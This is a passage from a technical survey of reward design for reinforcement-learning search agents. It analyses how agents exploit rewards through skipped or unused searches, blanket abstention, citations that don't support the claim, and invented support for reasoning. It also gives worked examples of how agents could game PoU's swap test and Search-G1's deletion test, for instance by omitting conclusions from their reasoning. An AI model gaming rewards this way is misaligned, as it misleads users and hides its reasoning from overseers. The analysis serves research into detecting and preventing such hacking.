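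That deduction may explain why the model avoided searching without the first stage. Each query needs its own markers, so searching gives the model more chances to break the format rules. Suppose a direct answer is always well formed and gets an average reward of 0.3, while a rollout with searches averages 0.5 before the deduction and breaks the format with probability m. The expected reward with searches is then 0.5 − 2m, which is below 0.3 if m is above 0.1. An agent that breaks the format in one search rollout out of ten would therefore gain no reward by searching, even though its answers are better. The developers don't offer this explanation. They mention the behavior only briefly, for one model, and give no rate or training curve.

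Their results also show that reinforcement learning can reduce reliance on memory. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on example rollouts, most of which included a search. One test question was when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The supervised model identified the king from memory as George III, searched only for the date of his death, and answered 29 January 1820. The agent trained by reinforcement learning first searched for the king's identity, found William IV, and gave the correct date, 20 June 1837.

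DeSA, the method in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, also has two stages, but its first is more demanding because it rewards retrieval recall. The second stage rewards EM alone. The table shows how the 3B agent changed, in per cent.

| 3B agent | Faulty rollouts | Retrieval recall | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on EM only | 23.36 | 59.50 | 36.00 |
| After DeSA's first stage | 14.60 | 62.55 | 29.2 |
| After DeSA's second stage | 6.96 | 64.50 | 40.33 |

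About half of the reduction in faulty rollouts came in the second stage, which used the same EM reward that had left 23.36 per cent of rollouts faulty when the researchers used it from the start. EM therefore doesn't always produce bad searching. It gives an agent that can already search well an incentive to keep doing so, because its searches lead to correct answers.

The researchers also tried subtracting 0.2 from the reward for each faulty rollout in the first stage. After that stage, 5.09 per cent of rollouts were faulty, compared with 14.60 per cent without the penalty. But the finished agent averaged 0.347 in EM across the test sets, against 0.363 without the penalty. Since reducing faults didn't improve EM, this supports the suspicion that many faults are symptoms of hard questions rather than the main cause of wrong answers, although the gap in EM is small and could reflect chance.

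Agents can also exploit a reward for retrieval recall. When the first stage ran for longer than about 50 steps, EM fell abruptly while recall kept rising, so the researchers switch to the second stage just before EM falls. In tests of switching after 50, 100 and 200 steps, agents that switched after the fall needed much more training to recover. Training in a single stage on the sum of the two rewards avoided the switch but gave a lower average EM, 0.350.

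### Paying for a search

Developers can add a bonus for searching instead of using a separate stage. Zhong and colleagues add 0.1 to the F1 reward of their SIGHT agent if it searched and its F1 is above 0. The F1 condition stops the agent from getting the bonus by searching and then giving an answer with an F1 of 0.

The bonus still favours unnecessary searches. Suppose the agent can answer a question from memory and is right 95 per cent of the time. Answering directly earns 0.95 on average. If it searches, ignores the results and gives the same answer, it earns 0.95 × 1.1, or 1.045. The formula depends only on whether the rollout contains a search, so the query can be unrelated to the question.

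The incentive to search is strongest where the agent needs the search least, because the expected bonus is 0.1 times the chance of a correct answer. The expected bonus is 0.095 on the question the agent knows and 0.04 on one where it has a 40 per cent chance. GRPO widens the difference, as it does with other small bonuses. If all five rollouts in a group answer correctly and only one skips the search, that rollout gets an advantage of −2 instead of the 0 it would get without the bonus.

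The F1+ reward, which deducts 0.1 for a missing search, creates the same incentive. An agent that remembers the answer can satisfy a retrieval-recall reward just as easily by putting the answer into its query. For example, a search for "Britney Spears McComb Mississippi" will probably return a passage containing the gold answer. The agent may be honestly checking its answer, but it earns the same reward if it never reads the passage.

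SIGHT's search counts don't show much wasted searching. The 7B agent averaged 1.10 searches per question on both NQ and TriviaQA, compared with about 1.6 for the Search-R1 agent. However, a 7B model that Zhong and colleagues trained without a search engine answered 52.54 per cent of the TriviaQA questions correctly, against 59.00 per cent for SIGHT. If memory is enough for around half of those questions, an agent that searches about once on nearly every question probably makes some unnecessary searches. The prompt, rather than the bonus, may be responsible for these searches, and the researchers' ablations remove other parts of the system but not the bonus.

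### Training on questions that need a search

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and train on questions that the model can't answer from memory, so that guesses are seldom rewarded. *R1-Searcher* compared two training sets. One included questions that a 7B model with a search engine needed more than 20 attempts to answer correctly, and the other replaced them with questions of medium difficulty. The agent trained without the hardest questions searched less often and averaged 58.8 per cent CEM on three test sets, against 60.8 per cent for the other agent.

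Difficulty is an imperfect guide to whether a question requires a search, because a question can be hard without requiring one. In the Dr. Zero method, one model writes questions and another learns to answer them. The writer is supposed to search for related passages and combine them into multi-hop questions, and its reward depends on how hard the questions are for the other model. When Qian and colleagues reproduced the method with two models, the writer produced more than 80 per cent of its "multi-hop" questions without searching. Most of the answers were already in the passage it started from.

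This is the same exploit as answering from memory, because the reward doesn't depend on the search that the developers wanted. Qian and colleagues replaced the difficulty reward with one based on how much the evidence helps. They take the log-probability of the gold answer when the model has all the intended passages, and subtract the highest log-probability it reaches by a shortcut, such as using no passages, a single passage, or the results of one search. A question that the model can answer from memory therefore earns the question writer almost nothing beyond a small reward for format.

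Across five models, agents trained on these questions scored 1.7 to 9.5 points higher on multi-hop test sets than agents trained with Dr. Zero. Qian and colleagues also changed the writer's material, giving it linked facts from a knowledge graph, so the new reward isn't the only cause of the gain.

### Paying the agent to abstain

Harder questions make guesses less likely to earn a reward, but under EM a wrong guess still scores no worse than abstaining. Rewarding abstention changes that, but it can easily make the agent abstain too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, a 7B agent received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for replying "not enough information". With that fixed reward set at only 0.05, the agent abstained on 99.9 per cent of questions and answered none correctly.

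The threshold formula doesn't predict this, because with a = 0.05 and c = 0 the agent should answer whenever it has more than a 5 per cent chance of being right. The likely cause is again that GRPO scales up small differences in reward. If one of 16 rollouts abstains and the rest answer wrongly, the abstention gets an advantage of about 3.9, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

This looks more like a training collapse than catastrophic reward hacking, the researchers' term for it. An agent that always abstains earns 0.05 per question, while the agent trained without an abstention reward was right 49.3 per cent of the time. The reward therefore fell during training, unless the untrained model was right on fewer than one question in twenty.

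A fixed reward of 0.5 for replying "I DON'T KNOW" is a clearer case of hacking, because reward rose while accuracy fell and the refusals are easy to see. Liu and colleagues trained a 3B agent this way, and it gave that reply to 53.1 per cent of questions and answered 30.6 per cent correctly. If a correct answer counts as 1, its average reward was about 0.57. An agent trained on correctness alone answered 45.1 per cent correctly and would earn 0.45 on the same scale.

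Their own method gives the 0.5 reward only if none of the eight rollouts in the group is correct. If each rollout is right with probability p, the average reward for refusing is 0.5 × (1 − p)⁷. Refusing therefore beats answering only when p is below about 0.15, whereas with a fixed reward of 0.5 it does so whenever p is below 0.5. They also switch the reward off early in training unless refusals fall below 5 per cent, and later for questions on which the rollouts give many different answers. With all of these rules, the 3B agent refused 16.8 per cent of questions and got 44.8 per cent right, almost the same as without any reward for refusing. Without the two rules for switching the reward off, it refused 35.2 per cent and got 37.8 per cent right.

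AWA-RL, the method in *To Answer or to Abstain*, sets a different abstention reward for each question. The researchers first measure how often an agent without abstention training answers the question correctly. If that share is p, abstaining earns

1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. Lower values encourage the agent to answer.

| Earlier success rate on the question | Abstention reward, γ = 1 | Abstention reward, γ = 0.2 |
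|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

If the agent's chance of being right is still p, it should answer when p is larger than the abstention reward, so the threshold is 0.5 for γ = 1 and about 0.25 for γ = 0.2. The researchers instead compare the abstention reward with p^γ. By their account, an agent with γ = 0.2 would never gain from abstaining, because p^γ is always at least 0.55. But their trained agent abstained on 19.2 per cent of questions, which fits the threshold of 0.25 better.

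A correction prevents the collapse that the fixed reward caused. It lowers the abstention reward when the agent abstains more often than the success rates imply. For example, if they imply abstaining on 20 per cent of questions and the agent abstains on 60 per cent, the abstention reward on a question with p = 0.4 drops from 0.17 to about −0.42 before smoothing, which is less than the reward for a wrong answer.

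The next table compares agents that had supervised training on 5,000 example rollouts before reinforcement learning. The figures are percentages averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Precision is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

| Abstention reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 | 55.9 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 | 64.9 |
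| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 13.3 | 74.7 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 | 66.2 |

AWA-RL reduced wrong answers by 15.7 percentage points and correct answers by 2.3 points. A fixed reward of 0.2 led to about as many wrong answers as AWA-RL but 4.1 points fewer correct ones, so adjusting the reward to each question seems to help. The fixed rewards didn't cause a collapse here, presumably because supervised training had already taught the agent to find answers. Without that training, AWA-RL raised precision by a similar amount, from 50.0 to 59.1 per cent, while correct answers fell from 49.3 to 45.9 per cent.

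One AWA-RL rollout shows the kind of guess that the reward discourages. The question asked for the length in miles of the highways in a certain city. The agent worked out that the city was Nanjing, but found only the density of its highways and the number of major roads. It considered answering 210 miles, based on a misreading of the density. That guess would have been worth trying under plain EM, but the agent replied that it didn't have enough information.

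Abstention rewards also lead agents to withhold answers they could have found. Liu and colleagues took the questions their 7B agent refused and tested an agent trained on correctness alone on them. That agent failed on 76.7 per cent in five attempts, so a similar agent could answer roughly a quarter of the refused questions. AWA-RL's refusals may also fall unevenly, because its abstention reward is highest where the model did badly before. Its researchers warn that people asking about minority cultures or less common languages could get "not enough information" more often than others.

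## Searching without using the results

An unused search is one whose results have no effect on the agent's reasoning or answer. It is harder to detect than a missing search, which leaves no query in the rollout's log, because it leaves the same log as a useful search, with a sensible query, a relevant passage and often a correct answer. For example, an agent that remembers that Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi might search for her birthplace, receive a passage that names the town, and give the answer it would have given anyway. This rollout receives an EM reward of 1, plus any bonus for searching.

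Counting searches doesn't reveal whether an agent uses the results. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* compared agents on questions that some answered correctly and others didn't. The agents that were right made 14 fewer searches on average but found the gold evidence far more often. To find out whether an agent uses what it retrieves, developers therefore have to change the retrieved text.

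### Changing the retrieved text

Deleting the passages shows whether the agent needed them. Replacing the key fact with a false one shows whether the agent follows the text when it conflicts with memory. The two tests can give different results when an agent reads its search results but doesn't need them for a given question. If it remembers McComb but trusts its sources, it will still answer "McComb" when the passage is deleted, but will answer "Tulsa" when an altered passage says Tulsa.

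In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a language model that writes one document for each query, which let them control whether the documents were relevant and true and whether their sources looked credible. They tested 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions that models can rarely answer from memory. When every document was irrelevant, the 7B Search-R1 agent answered 79.2 per cent of questions wrongly, up from 19.5 per cent. Most of its correct answers therefore depended on the documents.

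When every document contained false facts, all 12 systems still answered at least 10 per cent of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and one version of GPT-5-mini answered 60 per cent. They got almost none right on BrowseComp-Plus. The correct HotpotQA answers can't have come from the documents, so Rousseau and colleagues recommend that anyone who evaluates search agents on HotpotQA also test them without search. But keeping a correct answer despite false documents is useful to the person asking, so a developer still has to decide whether an answer from another source is acceptable.

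The choice of replacement text also matters when developers build the comparison into a reward. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards a search step by comparing the real context with an altered one. Agents averaged 0.430 exact match (EM) when the altered context contained random documents and 0.403 when it contained none. The developers attribute the gap to the deletion of passages, which shortens the text and biases the comparison.

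### Tool-call hacking

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PoU*, gave unused searches a name, tool-call hacking. They define it as raising the reward with tool calls that look correct but whose results the agent doesn't really use. A tool here is any source the agent can query, such as a web search engine, a page browser or a knowledge graph. They describe two signs:

- The agent settles on a few tools and neglects the others.
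- The agent makes calls, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what they return.

Ma and colleagues' main comparison is DeepResearcher, an agent that other researchers trained on the live web with rewards for format and correct answers. Ma and colleagues also retrained it with their larger set of tools and call this version DeepResearcher+. DeepResearcher+ sent 94.6 per cent of its calls to web search and only 3.2 per cent to the browser, which reads whole pages.

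Tool entropy summarises such a distribution in one number. If pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i, then

tool entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of an agent's tool use is 1.58 bits if it uses three tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. If the remaining 2.2 per cent of DeepResearcher+'s calls all went to a third tool, its entropy was about 0.36 bits. Ma and colleagues track entropy during training. It falls for the DeepResearcher baseline, while the agent trained with their method keeps a more balanced mix of tools.

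Low entropy is evidence of only the first sign. An agent can use web search for everything and still read every result carefully, or spread its calls evenly over four tools and ignore all the results. Web search may also be the best source for these questions. Ma and colleagues argue that outcome rewards cause the narrowing, because training reinforces whichever tool succeeds early and gives the agent little reason to try the others. That is plausible, but it describes poor exploration, which can occur even when the agent uses the results of every search.

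### The Proof-of-Use protocol

Ma and colleagues' method, Proof-of-Use (PoU), makes the agent declare which search results it used. Every retrieved item has an identifier. From the second step onwards, the agent must begin its reasoning by stating, yes or no, whether the last results were helpful. If it says yes, it must list the identifiers of the items that helped. Otherwise, it must list none.

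The first reward, for citations, checks these declarations. A step scores +1 if the markers are well formed, the list agrees with the verdict and every identifier exists in the results. Otherwise it scores −1. The reward is the average of these scores over all steps after the first, or 0 if the agent answers without calling a tool. A program can compute it without reading any of the text, so an agent that cites a random item each time earns the maximum reward.

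The second reward, the evidence-sensitive reward, is meant to catch that. Let q be the probability that the model gives to "yes" after reading the real results, and q′ the probability after the software has swapped some of the text. Then

evidence-sensitive reward = s × (q′ − q)

If the agent said yes, the software replaces the cited items with unrelated text and sets s to −1, so a fall in confidence earns a positive reward. If the agent said no, the software replaces one item with text that a language model wrote to look relevant to the query, and sets s to +1, because confidence should then rise. The software makes one swap per rollout, at a random step that passed the citation check.

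Suppose the agent reads the passage on Britney Spears's birthplace, says it is helpful, and cites it with confidence q = 0.9. If an unrelated passage lowers q to 0.3, the reward is −1 × (0.3 − 0.9) = 0.6. If q stays at 0.9, the reward is 0, because the agent would have called any text helpful.

The third reward concerns the answer and has two parts. One is answer support, for which a judge model scores from 0 to 1 how far the cited evidence supports the answer. It is 0 if the agent never searched or no step passed the citation check. Ma and colleagues avoid word-overlap scores here because an agent can maximise them by copying. The other part is correctness, which a judge scores against the gold answer. The two are mixed as

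answer reward = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

The weight α depends on c, a running average of the agent's correctness during training. It is set by α = σ(κ(τ − c)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, τ is a threshold and κ sets how sharply the weight changes. With illustrative values of τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, α is 0.88 when the agent is right 30 per cent of the time and 0.12 when it is right 70 per cent of the time. Training therefore favours supported answers at first and shifts towards correct ones as the agent's accuracy rises.

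The final reward is the average of the citation, evidence-sensitive and answer rewards, or −1 if the format is invalid. The table shows the rewards for five rollouts on the fragrance question with α at 0.5, assuming that the judge gives no support credit when the agent cites nothing and that the evidence-sensitive reward is 0 when there is no search to test.

| Rollout | Citation | Evidence-sensitive | Answer | Final reward |
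|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the right passage, confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, correct | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Cites the right passage, confidence stays at 0.9, correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cites a passage on the wrong singer, confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, answers "Houston" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Calls the results unhelpful, confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.7 after the swap, answers correctly from memory | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
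| Answers correctly without searching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The swap gives different rewards to the first two rollouts, which EM would score the same. But the reward also ranks a wrong answer, "Houston", above a correct one whenever α is above 0.4, so this is mostly a problem early in training, when α is high. The direct answer scores so low that an agent that could answer correctly without searching gains a lot by making a pointless search and calling the results unhelpful. PoU therefore rewards some of the unused searches it is meant to prevent.

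### Results against DeepResearcher and Search-R1

Ma and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on example rollouts that GPT-5 had written in the required format. They tested on 512 questions from each test dataset except Bamboogle, which is smaller. The table gives percentage scores on the two datasets they trained on. "PoU before RL" is the model trained only on the GPT-5 examples.

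| Agent | HotpotQA, F1 | HotpotQA, judge | 2WikiMultiHopQA, F1 | 2WikiMultiHopQA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (base model) | 55.9 | 63.0 | 44.6 | 47.9 |
| Search-R1 (instruction-tuned) | 45.7 | 52.5 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| DeepResearcher | 52.8 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 66.6 |
| DeepResearcher+ | 50.3 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| PoU before RL | 42.2 | 45.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |
| PoU | 54.9 | 67.2 | 68.3 | 78.0 |

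PoU leads clearly on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but the base Search-R1 agent has a higher F1 on HotpotQA. PoU also trails DeepResearcher in F1 on TriviaQA (77.6 to 78.4) and Bamboogle (69.5 to 71.0), and its F1 lead over Search-R1 on NQ is 0.1 points. PoU has the highest judge score on all seven datasets, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because PoU was the agent trained on a judge's scores for support and correctness. Its 2.9-point lead over DeepResearcher on HotpotQA is also only about 15 questions.

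Search-R1 searched a local collection, DeepResearcher the web, and PoU several sources. DeepResearcher+ is the fairest comparison because it had PoU's tools, and PoU beat it on every dataset in both F1 and judge score. However, DeepResearcher+ trained from scratch, without PoU's GPT-5 examples. The PoU model scored poorly before reinforcement learning, so the examples alone weren't enough. But Ma and colleagues report no agent that started from those examples and then trained on ordinary correctness, so we can't tell how much of PoU's lead comes from the evidence rewards and how much from a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

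Ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, could help here. Ma and colleagues describe theirs through training curves:

- Swapping text at two steps per rollout instead of one made training more stable and raised the final score.
- Giving support and correctness fixed, equal weights slowed early learning and lowered the final score.
- Removing the support reward made training very unstable, with frequent collapses late in the run.

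The paper's discussion gives no figures for these differences and omits the run most important to its claim, the one without the evidence-sensitive reward. The result with two swaps suggests that the reward helps, but doesn't show how much, or whether the agent came to depend more on its evidence.

### Whether PoU tests for use after training

Ma and colleagues give mostly indirect evidence that their trained agent, PoU, uses what its tools return. It calls a more balanced mix of tools, answers more questions correctly, and copes better with a useless tool. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, adding an irrelevant tool lowered DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8 and PoU's only from 45.6 to 43.9. The smaller drop shows that PoU chooses its tools more sensibly, but it doesn't show whether PoU's answers depend on what the tools return.

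In one direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content" and compared the next reasoning step of two agents. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, while PoU wrote that the result was unhelpful and that it would try another tool. Ma and colleagues say they saw the same contrast consistently in full rollouts, but they give no rate.

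The example is good evidence that DeepResearcher can invent support for its reasoning. It is weaker evidence about PoU, because PoU's training rewarded this verdict and a one-word response is much easier to recognise than a passage about the wrong person. A stronger test would be to replace the cited passages in all 512 HotpotQA rollouts and report how often each model's final answer changed.

### Search-G1

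Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Search-G1* that an agent may not use its search results because it never needed them. They therefore ask separately whether the model could have answered unaided and whether its answer relied on the evidence.

To test whether the model can answer without searching, researchers give it the question with searching disabled and check whether its reply contains the gold answer. To test whether its answer depends on the search results, they take a finished rollout, stop it just before the answer and delete the retrieved passages, but keep the question, the queries and the agent's reasoning. The model then answers again. If the new answer differs from the original, the rollout counts as relying on its evidence.

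Running both tests on every training rollout would take a lot of compute, so Cheng and colleagues run them on 300 separate questions and train two small classifiers to predict the results from the model's internal activations. One classifier uses the activations at the end of the prompt to estimate b, the probability that the model can answer unaided. The other uses the activations at the final answer to estimate d, the probability that deleting the evidence would change that answer. About every 25 updates, they rerun the tests on the latest model and refit both classifiers.

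The reward is then:

- −0.1 for an invalid output
- 0.05 for a wrong answer
- 1 + 0.5 × b for a correct answer without a search
- 1 + 0.6 × d × (1 − b) for a correct answer after one search, minus 0.02 if the agent searched more than once

| Correct rollout | b = 0.9 (model probably knows the answer) | b = 0.1 (model probably doesn't) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| One search, answer depends on the evidence (d = 0.9) | 1.05 | 1.49 |
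| One search, answer doesn't depend on it (d = 0.1) | 1.01 | 1.05 |

With d at 0.9, searching earns more than a correct direct answer when b is below about 0.52. An unused search never earns much, and a lucky guess on an unfamiliar question earns about the same as an unused search. Every correct answer earns at least 0.98 and every wrong one earns 0.05, so, unlike under PoU, evidence credit can't raise the reward for a wrong answer above the reward for a correct one.

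The extra terms matter most when all of a question's rollouts are equally correct, since the agent then learns nothing from EM alone. The new reward distinguished between rollouts in about 92 per cent of such groups on 2WikiMultiHopQA and just under half on NQ.

### What Search-G1 achieved

Cheng and colleagues tested the agents with a different change from the one used in training. When an agent had searched and answered correctly, they replaced the answer in the retrieved documents with a false one and let the agent answer again. The "kept" columns show the percentage of answers that stayed the same, so lower values mean the agent depended more on the text. The agents tested on each dataset were also trained on it.

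| Agent | NQ, EM | NQ, kept | NQ, searches | 2WikiMultiHopQA, EM | 2WikiMultiHopQA, kept | 2WikiMultiHopQA, searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 3B | 0.352 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 0.267 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Search-G1, 3B | 0.453 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0.368 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 0.417 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 0.422 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Search-G1, 7B | 0.512 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.475 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Search-G1 is more accurate than Search-R1, searches less and follows the retrieved text slightly more often. Cheng and colleagues modified the Search-R1 agent in this comparison by giving it a fixed bonus of 0.5 for correct direct answers. Several other trained agents came closer to Search-G1 than Search-R1 did. One of them, Search-E1, beat Search-G1 at 3B on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA by less than 0.01 EM. Over four training runs, Search-G1's improvement over Search-R1 on NQ was statistically clear on all measures,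 but its EM lead over the strongest competitor was not. When both agents were trained on NQ and tested on the other three datasets, Search-G1's lead over Search-R1 shrank to between 0.001 and 0.008.

In an audit on NQ, deleting the evidence left the answer unchanged in about 28 per cent of the 3B rollouts. Even Search-R1 kept its answer only about 5 per cent of the time when a document contradicted it, but that figure may understate how often searches go unused. The samples differ, but we should expect a large gap between the two figures if models often know the answer and still defer to a document that contradicts them.

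Human judgements give a third estimate without altering any text. For each method, annotators took 180 correct answers that 3B agents gave after searching and judged whether the retrieved evidence supported each one.

| 3B agent | Fully supported, per cent | Unsupported, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 47.2 | 17.2 |
| Agent rewarded by a GPT-5 judge | 67.8 | 8.3 |
| Search-G1 without credit for relying on evidence | 45.0 | 18.3 |
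| Search-G1 | 73.3 | 5.0 |

About one in six of Search-R1's correct answers were not supported by its search results, so they must have come largely from memory or guessing. The share of searches whose results went unused could be higher, since an agent may also remember an answer that its passages happen to support. The third row is the best evidence that the reward itself raised support, because removing the evidence credit brought support back down to Search-R1's level.

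The human audit also suggests that a simpler method, training with GPT-5 as judge, does nearly as well as Search-G1. Cheng and colleagues tested every agent on the same 600 NQ questions and combined correct direct answers with supported searched ones into a single score. Search-G1 scored 0.360, the agent trained with GPT-5 as judge 0.355 and Search-R1 0.275. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error, so the main advantage of Search-G1 here is that its training needs no judge calls.

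### How an agent could game these rewards

Under PoU, an agent's verdict on whether a passage is relevant can depend on the text even when its answer doesn't. Suppose the agent already remembers the answer, McComb. It searches, recognises that the retrieved passage is relevant, says yes and cites it. When the software swaps in an unrelated passage, the agent's confidence in that verdict drops from 0.9 to 0.3. The real passage supports the remembered answer, which is also correct. The agent therefore earns 0.87, the same reward it would have earned by reading the answer from the passage. The swap tests whether the agent recognises a relevant passage, but not whether it relies on that passage to answer.

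Developers could close this gap by letting the agent answer again after the swap, as Cheng and colleagues do after deleting the evidence. This takes more compute, because the model has to generate new text instead of only recomputing one probability.

The verdict reward also encourages exaggeration. An honest agent that is 70 per cent confident in a partly useful passage, and 10 per cent confident after the swap, earns 0.6. If it learns to give 100 and 0 per cent instead, it earns 1 without reading any better. Whenever the agent says no, the software adds plausible text that may be false, so training rewards the agent for finding such text helpful. This could make the agent easier to mislead, though Ma and colleagues don't test for that.

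Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, propose a reward with a different weakness. They score the agent's next reasoning step and query much as Qian and colleagues score gold answers, by how much access to the retrieved passages raises the average log-probability per token. To measure the log-probability without access, they leave the passages in place but block the model from attending to them, which avoids the length problem that *IG-Search* found. They combine this score with an outcome reward and report that it makes agents less likely to search merely to confirm a guess.

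Copying from the passage is an easy way to raise this score. If a typical copied token has a probability of 0.95 with the passage visible and 0.05 without it, the score is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. For a sentence that draws a conclusion from the passage in the agent's own words, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.3 per token, which gives a score of only about 0.7. Because the score covers reasoning and queries but not the final answer, the agent could paste a passage into its reasoning, get the higher score and still answer from memory. The outcome reward wouldn't prevent this if the remembered answer were correct.

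Search-G1 is harder to game in this way because its test examines the answer. But the test counts any change in the answer as reliance on the retrieved passages, so an agent that writes nonsense when they are removed passes as easily as one that read them carefully. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the unfamiliar, shortened text may cause some of the changes.

The deletion test also keeps the agent's reasoning, which can penalise careful work. If the agent writes "the passage gives her birthplace as McComb" before answering, the town's name remains after the deletion, so the answer stays the same and the agent appears to have ignored the evidence. An agent could raise its reward by leaving conclusions out of its reasoning, which would also make the reasoning harder for people to check. This was a small problem in the rollouts that Cheng and colleagues audited, where deleting the reasoning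 as well gave the same result about 95 per cent of the time. But the audit can't rule out that longer training would teach the agent to leave conclusions out.

The agent might also learn to fool the classifiers instead of passing the tests. Cheng and colleagues measured how well classifiers fitted at the start of training still worked at step 150, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 3B agent, the evidence classifier had fallen to 0.589 and the one for unaided answers to 0.482, while refitted classifiers scored 0.878 and 0.786. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was exploiting the classifiers, since training changes a model's activations anyway. But a frozen classifier would soon have been giving rewards almost at random. Agents trained with one did somewhat worse, scoring 0.357 EM on 2WikiMultiHopQA at 3B instead of 0.368 and making 3.2 searches per question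 instead of 2.8.

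## Citing sources that do not support the claim

Some search agents cite sources for their answers. A citation makes an answer easier to check only if the source supports the claim beside it. Many reward functions do not fully check for this support, so an agent can earn reward for citations that would mislead a reader who trusted them.

### Four kinds of bad citation

Suppose an agent answers the fragrance question with "Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi" and attaches a source. The citation can go wrong in four ways:

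- Invented source: the agent cites a biography that doesn't exist.
- Unretrieved source: the agent cites a real biography from memory, without having retrieved it in this rollout.
- Unsupportive source: the agent cites a passage it did retrieve, but the passage describes the fragrance and doesn't mention a birthplace.
- Unused source: the agent cites a retrieved passage that gives the birthplace, but it would have given the same answer without the passage.

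The table shows what each check would find.

| Bad citation | Does the source exist? | Did the agent retrieve it? | Does it support the claim? | Does swapping it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | No | No | No | Nothing to swap |
| Unretrieved | Yes | No | Possibly | Nothing to swap |
| Unsupportive | Yes | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Unused | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A program can check whether a citation's identifier is valid. If it numbers every retrieved passage and accepts only those numbers as citations, it catches both invented sources and real ones the agent never retrieved. Looking the source up in a public index catches only the invented ones.

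Checking for support is harder, because a person or a judge model has to read the passage and decide whether it entails the claim, meaning that anyone who believes the passage should also believe the claim. This check catches sources that don't support the claim, but it misses supporting sources that the agent didn't use to reach its answer. Only a test that changes the evidence can detect those, and even that test can mislead. If two passages both give a person's birthplace, replacing one leaves the answer unchanged, although the agent may have relied on both.

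*ATTRICITE* (2026) prevents its agent, a 4B model, from citing invented papers. The agent reads a passage with a missing citation, searches for candidates, and must choose a paper that it has retrieved and that the Semantic Scholar index lists. The reward depends on whether the agent recovers the original author's citation, which is only a proxy for whether the cited paper supports the claim. The agent earns nothing for finding an equally good paper and full credit for reproducing a poor citation.

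### What citation rewards pay for

A reward that only counts citations or checks their format, such as whether a source number follows each sentence, scores any of the four bad kinds of citation as highly as a good one. Inventing a reference takes less work than finding one, so these rewards give an agent no reason to look for a source that supports its claim. The citation reward in Proof-of-Use requires a valid identifier, which rules out invented and unretrieved sources but not sources that don't support the claim.

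Two measures come closer to the goal:

citation recall = claims that their cited sources support / claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Suppose an answer makes three claims, the agent has retrieved five passages, and exactly one passage supports each claim. The table compares five ways of citing. Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last column applies the citation reward from *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports. The reward is 0.6 × citation F1 + 0.4 × format score. Suppose also that every citation is well formed and that the format score depends only on this.

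| What the agent cites | Citations | Precision | Recall | F1 | 0.6 × F1 + 0.4 × format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right passage for each claim | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The right passage for one claim, nothing for the others | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| All five passages for every claim | 15 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| One unsupportive passage for each claim | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| One invented source for each claim | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

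When only one of five passages supports a claim, a reward for the number of citations is five times as high for citing all five as for citing only the right one. A reward for recall is the same in both cases, but it favours citing all five when the agent is unsure which one is right. If the agent picks the right passage 70 per cent of the time, citing one passage gives an average recall of about 0.7, while citing all five gives 1.

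Scoring citations by F1 mostly removes the incentive to cite every retrieved passage. If one of k passages is correct, citing all of them gives an F1 of 2/(k + 1), while citing one gives an expected F1 about equal to the probability p that it is the correct one. With five passages, citing all of them is therefore better than citing one only if p is below 0.33. Adding a second passage still raises the expected F1 if it is more than half as likely to be correct as the first, which is also the threshold for listing a second answer under token F1.

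These figures assume a strict test of support. Under the precision prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC*, the judge accepts a citation if the passage supports some key points of the statement, and rejects it if the two are almost unrelated. If the judge accepts three of the five passages for every claim, attaching all five to each claim earns an F1 of 0.75 and a total reward of 0.85. The judge may also accept the right passage as a citation for the false claim "Britney Spears was born in Jackson, Mississippi", since the passage supports the singer's name and the state.

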